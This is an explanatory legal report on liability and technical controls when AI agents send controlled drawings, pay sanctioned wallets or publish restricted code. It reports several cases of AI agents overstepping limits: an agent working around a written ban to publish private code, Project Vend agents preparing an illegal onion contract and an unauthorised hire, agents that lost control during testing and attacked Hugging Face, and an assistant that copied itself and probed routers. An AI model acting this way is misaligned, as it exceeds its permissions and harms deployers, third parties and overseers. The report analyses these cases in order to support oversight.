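The study did not cover export controls or sanctions, where the gap between the rule and its enforcement looks similar. OFAC can close a case with a cautionary letter or take no action. But following OFAC's compliance framework does not make a violation lawful, and a careful company can still have to pay a penalty.

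The most useful conclusion for deployers is that they must use technical controls to restrict what an agent can do, because a policy of reviewing its decisions afterwards is not enough.

### Where a deployer can stop a transfer

The table gives the probable effect of each measure on the three example cases if the deployer had adopted only that one.

| Measure | The drawing | The payments | The publication |
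|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the data the agent can open | Stops the email | No effect | Stops the copying, but also much of the agent's work |
| Limiting recipients and actions | Stops the email if only approved suppliers can receive files | No effect if the retailer approved the supplier by its trading name | Stops the posting |
| Automatic screening | Stops the email only if it checks the destination | Stops the first payment | No effect, since there is no named recipient |
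| Human approval | Depends on what the approver sees | Depends on what the approver sees | Probably stops the posting |
| Log review | Too late | Could stop most of the payments | Shortens the exposure |

**Data.** The engineering firm's surest protection is to keep controlled drawings out of the agent's reach, because the agent can't attach a file that it can't open. This works only if the firm knows which files are controlled. It also doesn't cover copies, since someone may have pasted the key dimensions into an email and the agent needs the mailbox to do its job. The camera maker has a harder choice, because an agent that fixes builds has to read the code.

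A list of approved recipients blocks transfers to everyone else, including recipients that no screening tool would flag. It does not block transfers to an approved supplier that later moves production to China or comes under sanctions. It also prevents an agent from contacting new suppliers, even if finding them is its job. The Ohio firm could let the agent write to anyone but attach files only for approved shops. The camera maker could easily have removed the account's permission to create public repositories. An agent might still paste the code into a public forum, so allowing only approved outgoing connections would block more transfers.

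**Screening.** Comparing each wallet with OFAC's list would have stopped the retailer's first payment. The check has to run before every payment, since OFAC can list an address at any time. It misses new wallets, which a blocked person can create in seconds, so Enzer and colleagues recommend buying data from analytics firms that attribute unlisted wallets to sanctioned persons. These attributions can be uncertain, and the retailer has to decide how much suspicion is enough to stop a payment. Enzer and colleagues also recommend screening at several stages, from the agent's instructions to the signing of the transaction, so that one faulty check doesn't let a prohibited payment through.

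**Human approval** works best when ordinary software can recognise the acts that need it, such as the first payment to a new supplier or a change from private to public. If the agent decides which acts are risky, nobody reviews the risky ones it wrongly judges safe. The approver also has to see the relevant facts. A procurement manager who sees six requests for a price will approve them all, unless the screen also displays the attachment, its export-control notice and the word "Shenzhen". For the retailer, approving each of 400 payments would soon become a formality. Asking for approval at the first payment, and again when the total passes $10,000, would take far less time.

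Enzer and colleagues suggest programming agents to pause when suspicious facts arise, record their analysis and pass some cases to a person. They warn that authorities may treat the lack of such a procedure as evidence of weak controls.

**Logs** show a transfer only after it has happened. The retailer's agent made about 40 payments a week, so a weekly check against OFAC's list would have limited the damage to roughly $20,000 instead of $200,000. Reading the log without that check would not have helped, because every entry looked like a normal invoice. An agent's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, so the log should record what the agent opened, sent and paid, and to whom.

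**A disclosure plan** can protect the penalty discount for reporting a violation before OFAC hears of it from somebody else, though it won't prevent violations or help with those nobody finds. A company can notify OFAC first and send the details later, generally within 180 days. Enzer and colleagues advise setting up the procedure in advance because agents act so quickly. At a minimum, the plan should say who can switch the agent off at any hour and who preserves the logs.

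### Why classification and identity checks are hard to automate

Most of these measures assume that the deployer knows which files are controlled and who is on the other end.

A file often doesn't contain enough information to show whether it is controlled. For example, the Commerce Department's list controls some chemical pumps according to their flow rate and the materials that touch the liquid, and a drawing of a single part may show neither. The list also specifically includes code that removes a frame rate limit on some thermal cameras, so a small edit could change a software module's status. A part designed for a military aircraft may look just like a civilian one. A language model could do a useful first sort, especially if the deployer sets it to err toward flagging files, but for doubtful files it would need to ask an engineer what the part is for.

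**Nationality.** An email address doesn't show its owner's citizenship, and a name is a poor guide. Asking everyone for their citizenship can also cause legal trouble. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims that its export compliance checks had discriminated against some non-citizen workers.

Screening tools usually start by locating a party from its internet address, which people can disguise with a virtual private network (VPN). OFAC's 2021 guidance suggests looking for known VPN addresses and for improbable logins, such as one from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan. These checks work less well when the other party is also an agent. If a buyer in Tehran rents a server in Virginia for its agent, the address shows Virginia, and the agent may never log in from anywhere else.

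Ownership is also difficult to check because many countries keep shareholder registers private and owners can hide behind nominees. OFAC's 50 percent rule blocks any company in which blocked persons together own at least half, directly or indirectly. Suppose a blocked person owns 50% of company A, which owns 50% of company B. The person's economic share of B is only 25%, but B is blocked, because A is blocked and owns half of it. Software can do this arithmetic instantly if it has the ownership figures.

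Under one of BIS's red flags, an exporter that knows a foreign party has an owner on certain restricted lists would have to find out how much of the party that owner holds or, if it couldn't, get any licence that the owner's listing requires. BIS suspended this red flag until November 9, 2026, so deployers should check whether it now applies. If an agent finds a listed shareholder on a supplier's website, the exporter might have the knowledge that triggers this duty, though it isn't clear that BIS would treat the agent's finding as the exporter's.

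### How reliably agents observe legal limits

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that ran small shops in the company's offices in San Francisco, New York and London. In the phase reported in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive.

A product engineer asked two AI agents, Seymour Cash and Claudius, to consider a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Seymour Cash researched wholesalers and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides to settle any difference from the January price. The agents were ready to go ahead, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee told them about the law. Separately, Claudius began negotiating to hire an employee as a security officer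 at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though nobody had authorised it to hire anyone.

These are anecdotes, so they give no failure rate. Many of the customers were trying to trick the agents, Anthropic had added no special safeguards, and current models are much more capable. The mistake is still relevant to restricted transfers, because the agents failed to connect an ordinary-looking request with an obscure rule, and they followed the rule once somebody explained it. Emailing a drawing to get a price looks just as ordinary, and a standing instruction to check every file for export-control notices might well have prevented the transfer.

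Instructions would help less in the publication case, where the agent worked around an existing written ban. Its behaviour looks more like that in Gervais and Nay's server experiment, where an agent facing obstacles kept changing its methods but never its goal. The deployer can reliably stop such an agent only by withholding the permission it needs to act.

The shop also offers some evidence against using one agent to supervise another. Seymour Cash, the supervising agent, cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. If the Ohio firm's agent fails to recognize a controlled drawing, a second copy of the same model may well miss it too. Requiring Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times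 before making an offer, was among the most effective changes. Claudius also had no access to a payment system, so it had to go to a person before buying anything.

A deployer can test its agent by planting traps, such as a blocked wallet among ordinary invoices. But testing can't easily prove that a failure is very rare. If an agent passes 300 independent tests without a mistake, the deployer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests. Ordinary list-checking code doesn't have this problem, so deployers should use it wherever a rule reduces to a list, and rely on the model's judgment only where nothing simpler works.

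### Contracts and insurance

Software vendors' standard terms typically leave export and sanctions risk with the customer. The customer promises to obey the relevant laws, and the vendor caps its liability, often at about a year's fees. If the retailer pays its vendor $2,000 a month, the vendor's liability would be capped at $24,000, while the retailer's base penalty would be $100,000 even if it disclosed the violations.

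Enzer and colleagues recommend contract terms that divide the risk more deliberately. These include an indemnity, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses, and a carve-out that removes the liability cap for sanctions violations. A contract can also require the other side to run its own compliance programme and set out when a platform may freeze a transaction. These lawyers mainly advise platforms, so the indemnity may instead require the deployer to cover the platform's losses. They also suggest that websites define "user" to include software acting for a person and require agents to log their acceptance of the terms, so a deployer could be held to terms that only its agent has read.

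An indemnity is useful only if the company that gave it can pay, and courts may refuse to enforce one that covers a deliberate violation.

Contracts could also give the deployer information, such as a model's known failures. Reed and colleagues expect vendors to resist making promises about agents, because the main risk is acts that nobody can predict. Regulators can strengthen the customer's position. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to ensure that suppliers of outsourced services disclose material problems, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. IT suppliers responded by offering special terms for the sector. OFAC and BIS have no general rule of this kind, so a small retailer has to accept what the vendor offers.

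Insurance is more likely to pay for lawyers and an investigation than for the penalty. UK financial firms, for example, are not allowed to insure against fines from the Financial Conduct Authority. Commercial policies often contain a sanctions clause, which releases the insurer from any payment that would break sanctions law.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European policy think tank Interface, proposes special insurance for AI agents, modelled on the UK's rules for self-driving cars. The insurer would compensate the victim promptly and then recover the money from the party responsible. This would help a customer whose savings an agent had misspent, but restricted transfers often have no victim to compensate. If the insurer paid OFAC's fines instead, the retailer would have much less reason to check wallet addresses, unless its premiums depended on those checks.

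## What the developer answers for

A deployer that has paid a penalty for its agent's transfer will probably ask whether the agent's developer should share the cost. Somebody the agent harmed could also sue the developer for damages, and a government could act against it directly. But most of the law on defective products exists to compensate injured people, and a restricted transfer often injures nobody who could bring a case.

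### Claims by people the agent harmed

Suppose the pump part in the drawing case belongs to a client of the Ohio engineering firm, and the client loses sales after the Shenzhen shop copies the design. The client would normally sue the firm first, for breach of confidence. If the firm can't pay, the client may sue the agent's developer.

In a negligence claim, the client must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the loss. The developer would dispute the duty because it had never heard of the client, and causation because the firm decided which folders the agent could open. Even if the client proves both, it may be unable to show that the developer was careless. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. A developer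 that tests its agent thoroughly may still sell one that emails the wrong file once in every 100,000 tasks. That developer has probably not been negligent, so the client bears the loss.

Product liability depends more on the product than on the maker's conduct. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. For an AI agent, the alternative might be a design that stops and asks when it reads an export-control notice. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn, so a developer whose tests showed that its coding agent sometimes publishes private code to get a build to pass should tell its customers.

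Courts developed these rules for physical goods, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that software agents complicate them. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. Under that distinction, a missing check on recipients looks like a defect, while an agent's mistaken advice that a part is uncontrolled may look more like expression. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists open-source release and internal deployment among the situations that strain the scope of product liability. A developer that runs an agent only for its own staff has not sold it to anyone.

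The type of loss is a bigger obstacle than the definition of a product. US courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product cases, and often in negligence cases too. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the maker of faulty ship turbines was not liable in tort for repair costs and lost income, because the turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court left commercial parties to protect themselves by contract. The client's lost sales are financial, and the client has no contract with the developer.

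Payments to a blocked person could, in rare cases, lead to a claim over a physical injury. If the person behind the photo editor's wallet financed a terrorist attack, American victims could sue under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which also allows claims against those who knowingly give substantial assistance. But in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an attack in Istanbul by failing to remove the Islamic State's accounts, because the companies had provided the same service to everyone and had not consciously taken part in the attack. A developer that sells a general-purpose payment agent is in a similar position, unless it knows who is being paid.

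### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes several things easier for claimants. Software is now expressly a product, including software used over the internet. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault. When deciding whether an AI product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

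Evidence rules matter when nobody can fully explain what a model did. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer that still controls its product through updates cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale.

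None of this does much for a fined company. Only natural persons have a right to compensation under the directive, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. The directive also limits the kinds of damage it covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
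- destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes

If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family can claim under the directive. A retailer in Munich that pays a sanctions fine because of its agent can't, because only natural persons can claim and a fine isn't on the directive's list of compensable damage. A sole trader is a natural person but still couldn't claim for the fine. The directive's recitals expressly provide that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability.

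The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have come closer to helping a fined company. It covered fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The company would still have had to show that national law lets it recover a fine at all. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a fined company in the EU depends on its contract and on national law, which varies.

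### A deployer that wants its fine back

The online retailer needs a legal basis for making someone else pay its OFAC penalty, and US federal law provides no obvious one. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to let one antitrust violator claim contribution from the others, because Congress had not created such a right. The sanctions and export control statutes don't create one either.

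Some courts object on principle to a company passing its penalty on to someone else. Safeway, a British supermarket chain, tried to recover a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed for the infringement. In *Safeway v. Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the law had made the company personally responsible. If a company could always recover its fine, the fine would have less effect on how the company behaves.

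This objection is weaker against a strict liability penalty, because the company may have done nothing wrong. American courts often let clients recover tax penalties caused by their accountant's carelessness. The retailer could argue that it relied on its vendor's claim that the payment agent was "sanctions-compliant." That argument is much stronger than one based on a general duty to build safe software, since accountants owe their clients a professional duty and software vendors usually don't. The reliance argument would be weaker if the vendor's manual told customers to switch on address screening and the retailer hadn't.

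The outcome of most of these disputes will depend on the contract. Baker Botts, a law firm, suggests that companies using third-party agents may want an indemnity that covers regulatory enforcement as well as claims by outsiders. Without one, the usual cap on liability would leave the retailer to pay most of the penalty, even if the vendor admitted that the agent was faulty.

In the payments case, the vendor built its agent on another company's model. The retailer has no contract with the model's developer and has suffered no injury that product liability covers. The developer didn't choose the wallet or send the money. Unless the vendor has its own contractual claim, the vendor or the retailer bears the cost. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. This chain of contracts is probably the most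 ordinary example of such a gap. California's ban on the autonomy defence doesn't close it, because the ban doesn't give the retailer a claim.

| Loss | US tort claim against the developer | New EU directive | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's sanctions penalty | Unlikely | No | Yes, if the terms allow it and up to any cap |
| The client's lost sales after the drawing leaks | Unlikely | No | Against the engineering firm only |
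| A consumer's deleted photographs | Uncertain | Yes | Possibly, subject to the terms |
| Harm to national security | No | No | No |

### Weil's argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has made the best-known case for holding AI developers liable even when they took reasonable care. Not all of its premises apply to restricted transfers.

According to an essay in the magazine Noema, companies that don't bear the costs of the harm they cause feel freer to take risks. Few people dispute this in general, though the size of the effect depends on how much a developer already loses through bad publicity and departing customers.

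Weil's next premise is that negligence law leaves too much of the cost with victims. Under current law, as the Noema essay describes it, plaintiffs have to prove that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. A new technology may have few such precautions. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Weil told Bloomberg an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and still leave nobody liable. This is too pessimistic for restricted transfers. The engineering firm is liable for a civil penalty for the email to Shenzhen even if no one had a guilty mind.

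In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, he also expects AI harms to be fairly concentrated and traceable, if imperfectly, to particular systems and their developers and deployers. That makes lawsuits a better tool for AI harms than for harms with millions of small causes. The premise holds for the drawing, where the firm's mailbox contains the email, but less well for a chain of agents that keep no records of what they pass to one another.

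The last premise concerns disasters. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. Weil concedes in the LawAI commentary that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes allowing punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, and requiring liability insurance. A developer would then pay, while it still has the money, for the risk it took. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three changes to make companies answer for both their systems' conduct and catastrophic risks.

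One objection is that it is too early to rely on tort law while norms for AI are still forming. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes this argument. He also supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, partly because a patchwork of state liability rules would burden small developers. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) replies to him. The objection about timing has weakened since 2025, as agents now do far more and some have caused damage. But his concern about small developers still has some force, because a large company can insure against a rare loss much more easily than a start-up can.

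Herbosch puts more weight on users who understood an agent's limits and used it recklessly anyway. That fits the camera maker, which knew its agent's account could create public repositories, but applies poorly to a small shop that bought a finished product. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all these risks.

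Asking who could have prevented each transfer with the least effort makes the disagreement easier to resolve. In the payments case, that is arguably the vendor. If 5,000 retailers use the same agent, the vendor can write the address check once, whereas otherwise each retailer's finance director has to think of it. In the drawing case, it is the firm, because only the firm knows which of its drawings are controlled. Strict liability for developers would make sense for the payments but would help less in the drawing case, where developers could do little except raise prices or block all attachments.

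Neither approach includes a rule for who should be paid when the public is harmed. If the Shenzhen shop passes the drawing to a weapons programme, the loss falls on everyone made slightly less safe, and no individual can prove a share of it. Punitive damages don't solve this, because somebody has to win a case before a court can add them. In Weil's framework, a government penalty would have to replace damages. OFAC already imposes such penalties under strict liability, but usually on the deployer.

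By extension of Weil's reasoning, Congress could let OFAC or BIS fine a developer whose agent makes a restricted transfer, perhaps only if the developer left out a check that ordinary software could perform. That would cover address screening but spare developers from classifying every customer's drawings. Congress could also leave the penalty with the deployer and stop vendors from capping their liability for it, so that the seller of a faulty agent bears some of the cost. The second option is simpler, but it depends on the deployer having the money and the will to sue its vendor.

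### Bills in Congress

Stanciuc reports that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This approach works only if existing law makes creators liable, and several members of Congress evidently doubt that it does.

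Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty, and selling a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could also be liable. The bill would restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which would probably matter most to a deployer that had been fined. Its sponsors were mainly concerned with people harmed by chatbots, particularly children.

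*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is close to Weil's position. The draft would help the engineering firm's client more than the firm, since the firm is a customer and not a third party.

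Hawley has also joined Senator Chris Murphy in proposing liability for developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. An agent that emails a drawing or pays an invoice isn't hacking, so this bill wouldn't cover any of the three example cases. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a broader bipartisan push that would impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced models for misuse of those models.

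Some proposals could also reduce developers' exposure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with a provision overriding state AI laws. A duty of care is roughly the negligence standard that Weil finds inadequate. Depending on its wording, the override might remove laws such as California's ban on the autonomy defence. It would be less likely to affect general state laws on unfair business practices, which are the basis of the most important current case.

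### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The case concerns a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and other incidents during testing. A state can sue to protect the public without showing that it lost money itself, a requirement that defeats most private claims over restricted transfers.

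The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and knowingly developed advanced models without adequate ones. The second is public nuisance, a very old doctrine about conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Under this claim, the nuisance is the danger that OpenAI's testing poses to anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

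The state says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knows about and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the state is seeking restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have often counted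 violations by the number of people affected, and a million misled customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said the company had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. The reply could help OpenAI on remedies, because a court has less reason to order changes that a company has already made. It helps less on liability, because a problem can be foreseeable even if every lab shares it.

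Foreseeability is central to California's case. The state rejects the "rogue" AI explanation and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it argues, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a general trend towards holding the people and companies behind an agent accountable for it. OpenAI is easier to hold liable than most developers, however, because it built the models, ran the agents and set their tasks. It was developer, deployer and user at once, so there is no need to divide the blame between it and a customer.

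If one of those agents had sent controlled technology to a foreign server during a test, OpenAI would have been the obvious exporter, and BIS could have penalised it without proving that the transfer was foreseeable. The suit therefore adds little where a developer runs its own agents. It matters more as a model for suing a developer over agents that customers run. A state could allege that the company kept selling an agent and advertising it as safe when it knew the agent would leak files.

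The Unfair Competition Law covers practices that break other laws, so California could in theory base a claim on violations of sanctions or export rules. But in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business with Burma, because it interfered with the sanctions Congress had chosen. A state penalty for paying a blocked person would face the same objection. The objection would be much weaker against a claim that a developer lied to Californians about its agent's safeguards.

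Nuisance liability is less predictable. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous, and they eventually agreed to pay $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance to the making and selling of a lawful product. One email to Shenzhen doesn't seem to be a nuisance in either state, but a widely sold agent that regularly publishes its customers' controlled code might be one in California.

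Other states may combine nuisance with ordinary tort claims. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. If courts accept the strict liability claim, US law would move closer to what Weil wants without any action by Congress.

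### Software that its author no longer controls

OpenAI could switch its agents off, but some developers can't because the software they released now runs without them. The closest sanctions cases concern Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency "mixer" that pools users' coins so that outsiders can't easily trace them. Much of it consists of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change or delete the core contracts.

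OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) the Fifth Circuit held that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The emergency powers statute lets the government block foreign persons' property, and the court reasoned that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were nobody's property because no one could own them or exclude others from using them. The court did not decide how the law applies to contracts that someone can still change. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

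The ruling concerned the software and left open whether people who wrote it or kept helping others use it are liable. Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the developers, with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. They argued that Storm and his partners had kept running and profiting from the service, including its website, while knowing that North Korean hackers were using it. Storm responded that he didn't control the contracts or hold anybody's money. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the money transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two. The deadlock doesn't settle whether continued support for uncontrollable software can be a sanctions crime. Later that month a senior Justice Department official said that merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime.

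The nearest AI equivalent to the software in *Van Loon* is an open-weight model, since its publisher can't withdraw copies or see what an agent built on it does. *Van Loon* applies to such models only loosely, because a company can own the copyright in a model even if it can't control the copies. But the court's reasoning suggests OFAC would have trouble sanctioning a freely available model itself. OFAC could still sanction a group that uses the model to move money and list the group's wallets.

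Storm's prosecution is more relevant to publishers that stay involved after release. A company that releases weights and does nothing further for a particular user gives the government little basis for a case. If it also hosts the model, sells support to a customer in Iran, or helps a blocked person adapt it, it is providing a service and can violate sanctions like any other service provider, even if it can no longer control the original file.

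The camera maker in the publication case runs a model of this kind. Common open-source licences provide software "as is" and disclaim liability, so a contract claim against the publisher is unlikely to succeed. The new EU directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects instead. A large AI company that releases a model to win customers for its paid services may be acting commercially, and courts will have to decide when such a release counts as commercial.

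Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that openness should not excuse a lack of care. He compares such an excuse to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from being sued for the harm they did. In his view, the public benefit of a free model does not remove the usual reasons for requiring its developer to be careful. This is persuasive, but the developer has to take that care before release, because it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. For example, it could test whether the model ignores written bans when a task gets difficult, and publish the results.

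Such a duty would still do little for the camera maker. Its losses would be mostly financial, it had removed none of the agent's permissions, and it could have run the same test itself. Someone with a physical loss would have a better claim, provided the model's behaviour hadn't changed too much in the meantime. Customers often retrain open-weight models, and some remove the safeguards. The EU directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as its manufacturer, so a company that removes a model's refusal to send controlled files would become responsible for the resulting defect.

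## Proposals to identify agents and to bind them to the law

The authorities can't enforce the law against exporters or deployers if they can't trace the agent. The three example cases avoid this problem because each agent used its deployer's mailbox, wallet or account. But agents increasingly hire other agents, sometimes for only a few minutes, and an investigator may later find only a model's name in a log. Some lawyers and engineers therefore want agents to carry proof of whom they act for. Others want to put legal duties on the agents themselves.

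### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two problems in identifying AIs. Thin identity means tying each act of an AI to a human principal. Thick identity means telling AI agents apart as lasting actors with coherent goals, so that the law can apply penalties or permissions to a particular agent.

In the paper's example, a person lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to inspect nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the version of the assistant that appears in the log. Thin identity would give the FBI a person to question, and thick identity would show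 whether the copies and the borrowed models amounted to one actor or many.

Enforcing the rules on restricted transfers mostly requires only thin identity, because BIS and OFAC penalise legal persons and civil liability rarely depends on what an agent was trying to do. BIS would want to know that the email to Shenzhen came from the Ohio engineering firm's agent, but it wouldn't care whether the copy of the model that found the machine shop was the same agent as the copy that wrote the email. Thick identity would become important only if legislators started to regulate agents directly.

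### Agent IDs and signed delegation

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID would contain a unique identifier and attributes such as safety documentation, past incidents and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. The company running the agent would send the ID with each request to an outside service. A service that noticed an agent misbehaving could report the ID to that company, which could shut the instance down. Ordinary access keys don't allow this, because a key identifies a customer to one service and isn't carried over when the agent uses another.

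Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which police investigate scam calls by a group of agents and follow the links between IDs back to the original agent and its user. They claim only a modest benefit here, since the police could probably have traced the internet addresses instead, with more time and effort. They recommend limited experiments, mainly with agents that make payments or contact people, and would let agents without IDs keep using services.

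An ID identifies the agent but doesn't show who gave it permission to act. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, supply that link by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The user logs in with an identity provider, such as Google or an employer's login system. The provider signs a token that identifies the user.
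2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent receives its own token, which contains an identifier and can also describe its abilities and limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a website, a payment service or another agent, which verifies them and checks that the request falls within the permission.

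South and colleagues argue that plain-language limits aren't enough, because a phrase like "sensitive data" is ambiguous and an attacker can trick a model into misreading it. They propose that a model translate the user's instruction into formal rules about particular files and services, which the user would review and ordinary software would enforce. Even a confused or hijacked agent couldn't open a folder that the rules exclude. The weak point is the review, since few people read a long list of permissions carefully.

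The 2025 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that agents often impersonate their users, for example by operating a logged-in browser, so outside services can't tell the two apart. If the agent has a separate identity, a token can name both the user and the agent, which records from the start that software acted and for whom.

The record is much harder to keep when one agent delegates to another. OAuth assumes that a person gives consent on the spot and that one program then deals with one service. According to *AI Identity* (2026), companies that use OAuth unchanged end up letting the agent reuse its user's token or giving it a broad permanent key, and both practices destroy accountability. There is also no standard format for recording a chain of delegations. NIST (the US standards body) and industry guidelines both treat this as an obstacle to business adoption. If the Ohio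 firm's agent passed the drawing to a sourcing agent, which passed it to a third company's agent, today's tokens might record only the first handover.

South and colleagues suggest that the second agent translate the first agent's limits into rules for its own system and send them back for approval. That would give each company a record of what it agreed to. It might also have kept the drawing's export-control notice from being lost, if the limits mentioned it.

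### Current work on standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its work on the problem with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026). The paper describes a possible project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, which builds model systems from commercially available products. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth and study logs that trace an act to the agent and then to the human who delegated the permission.

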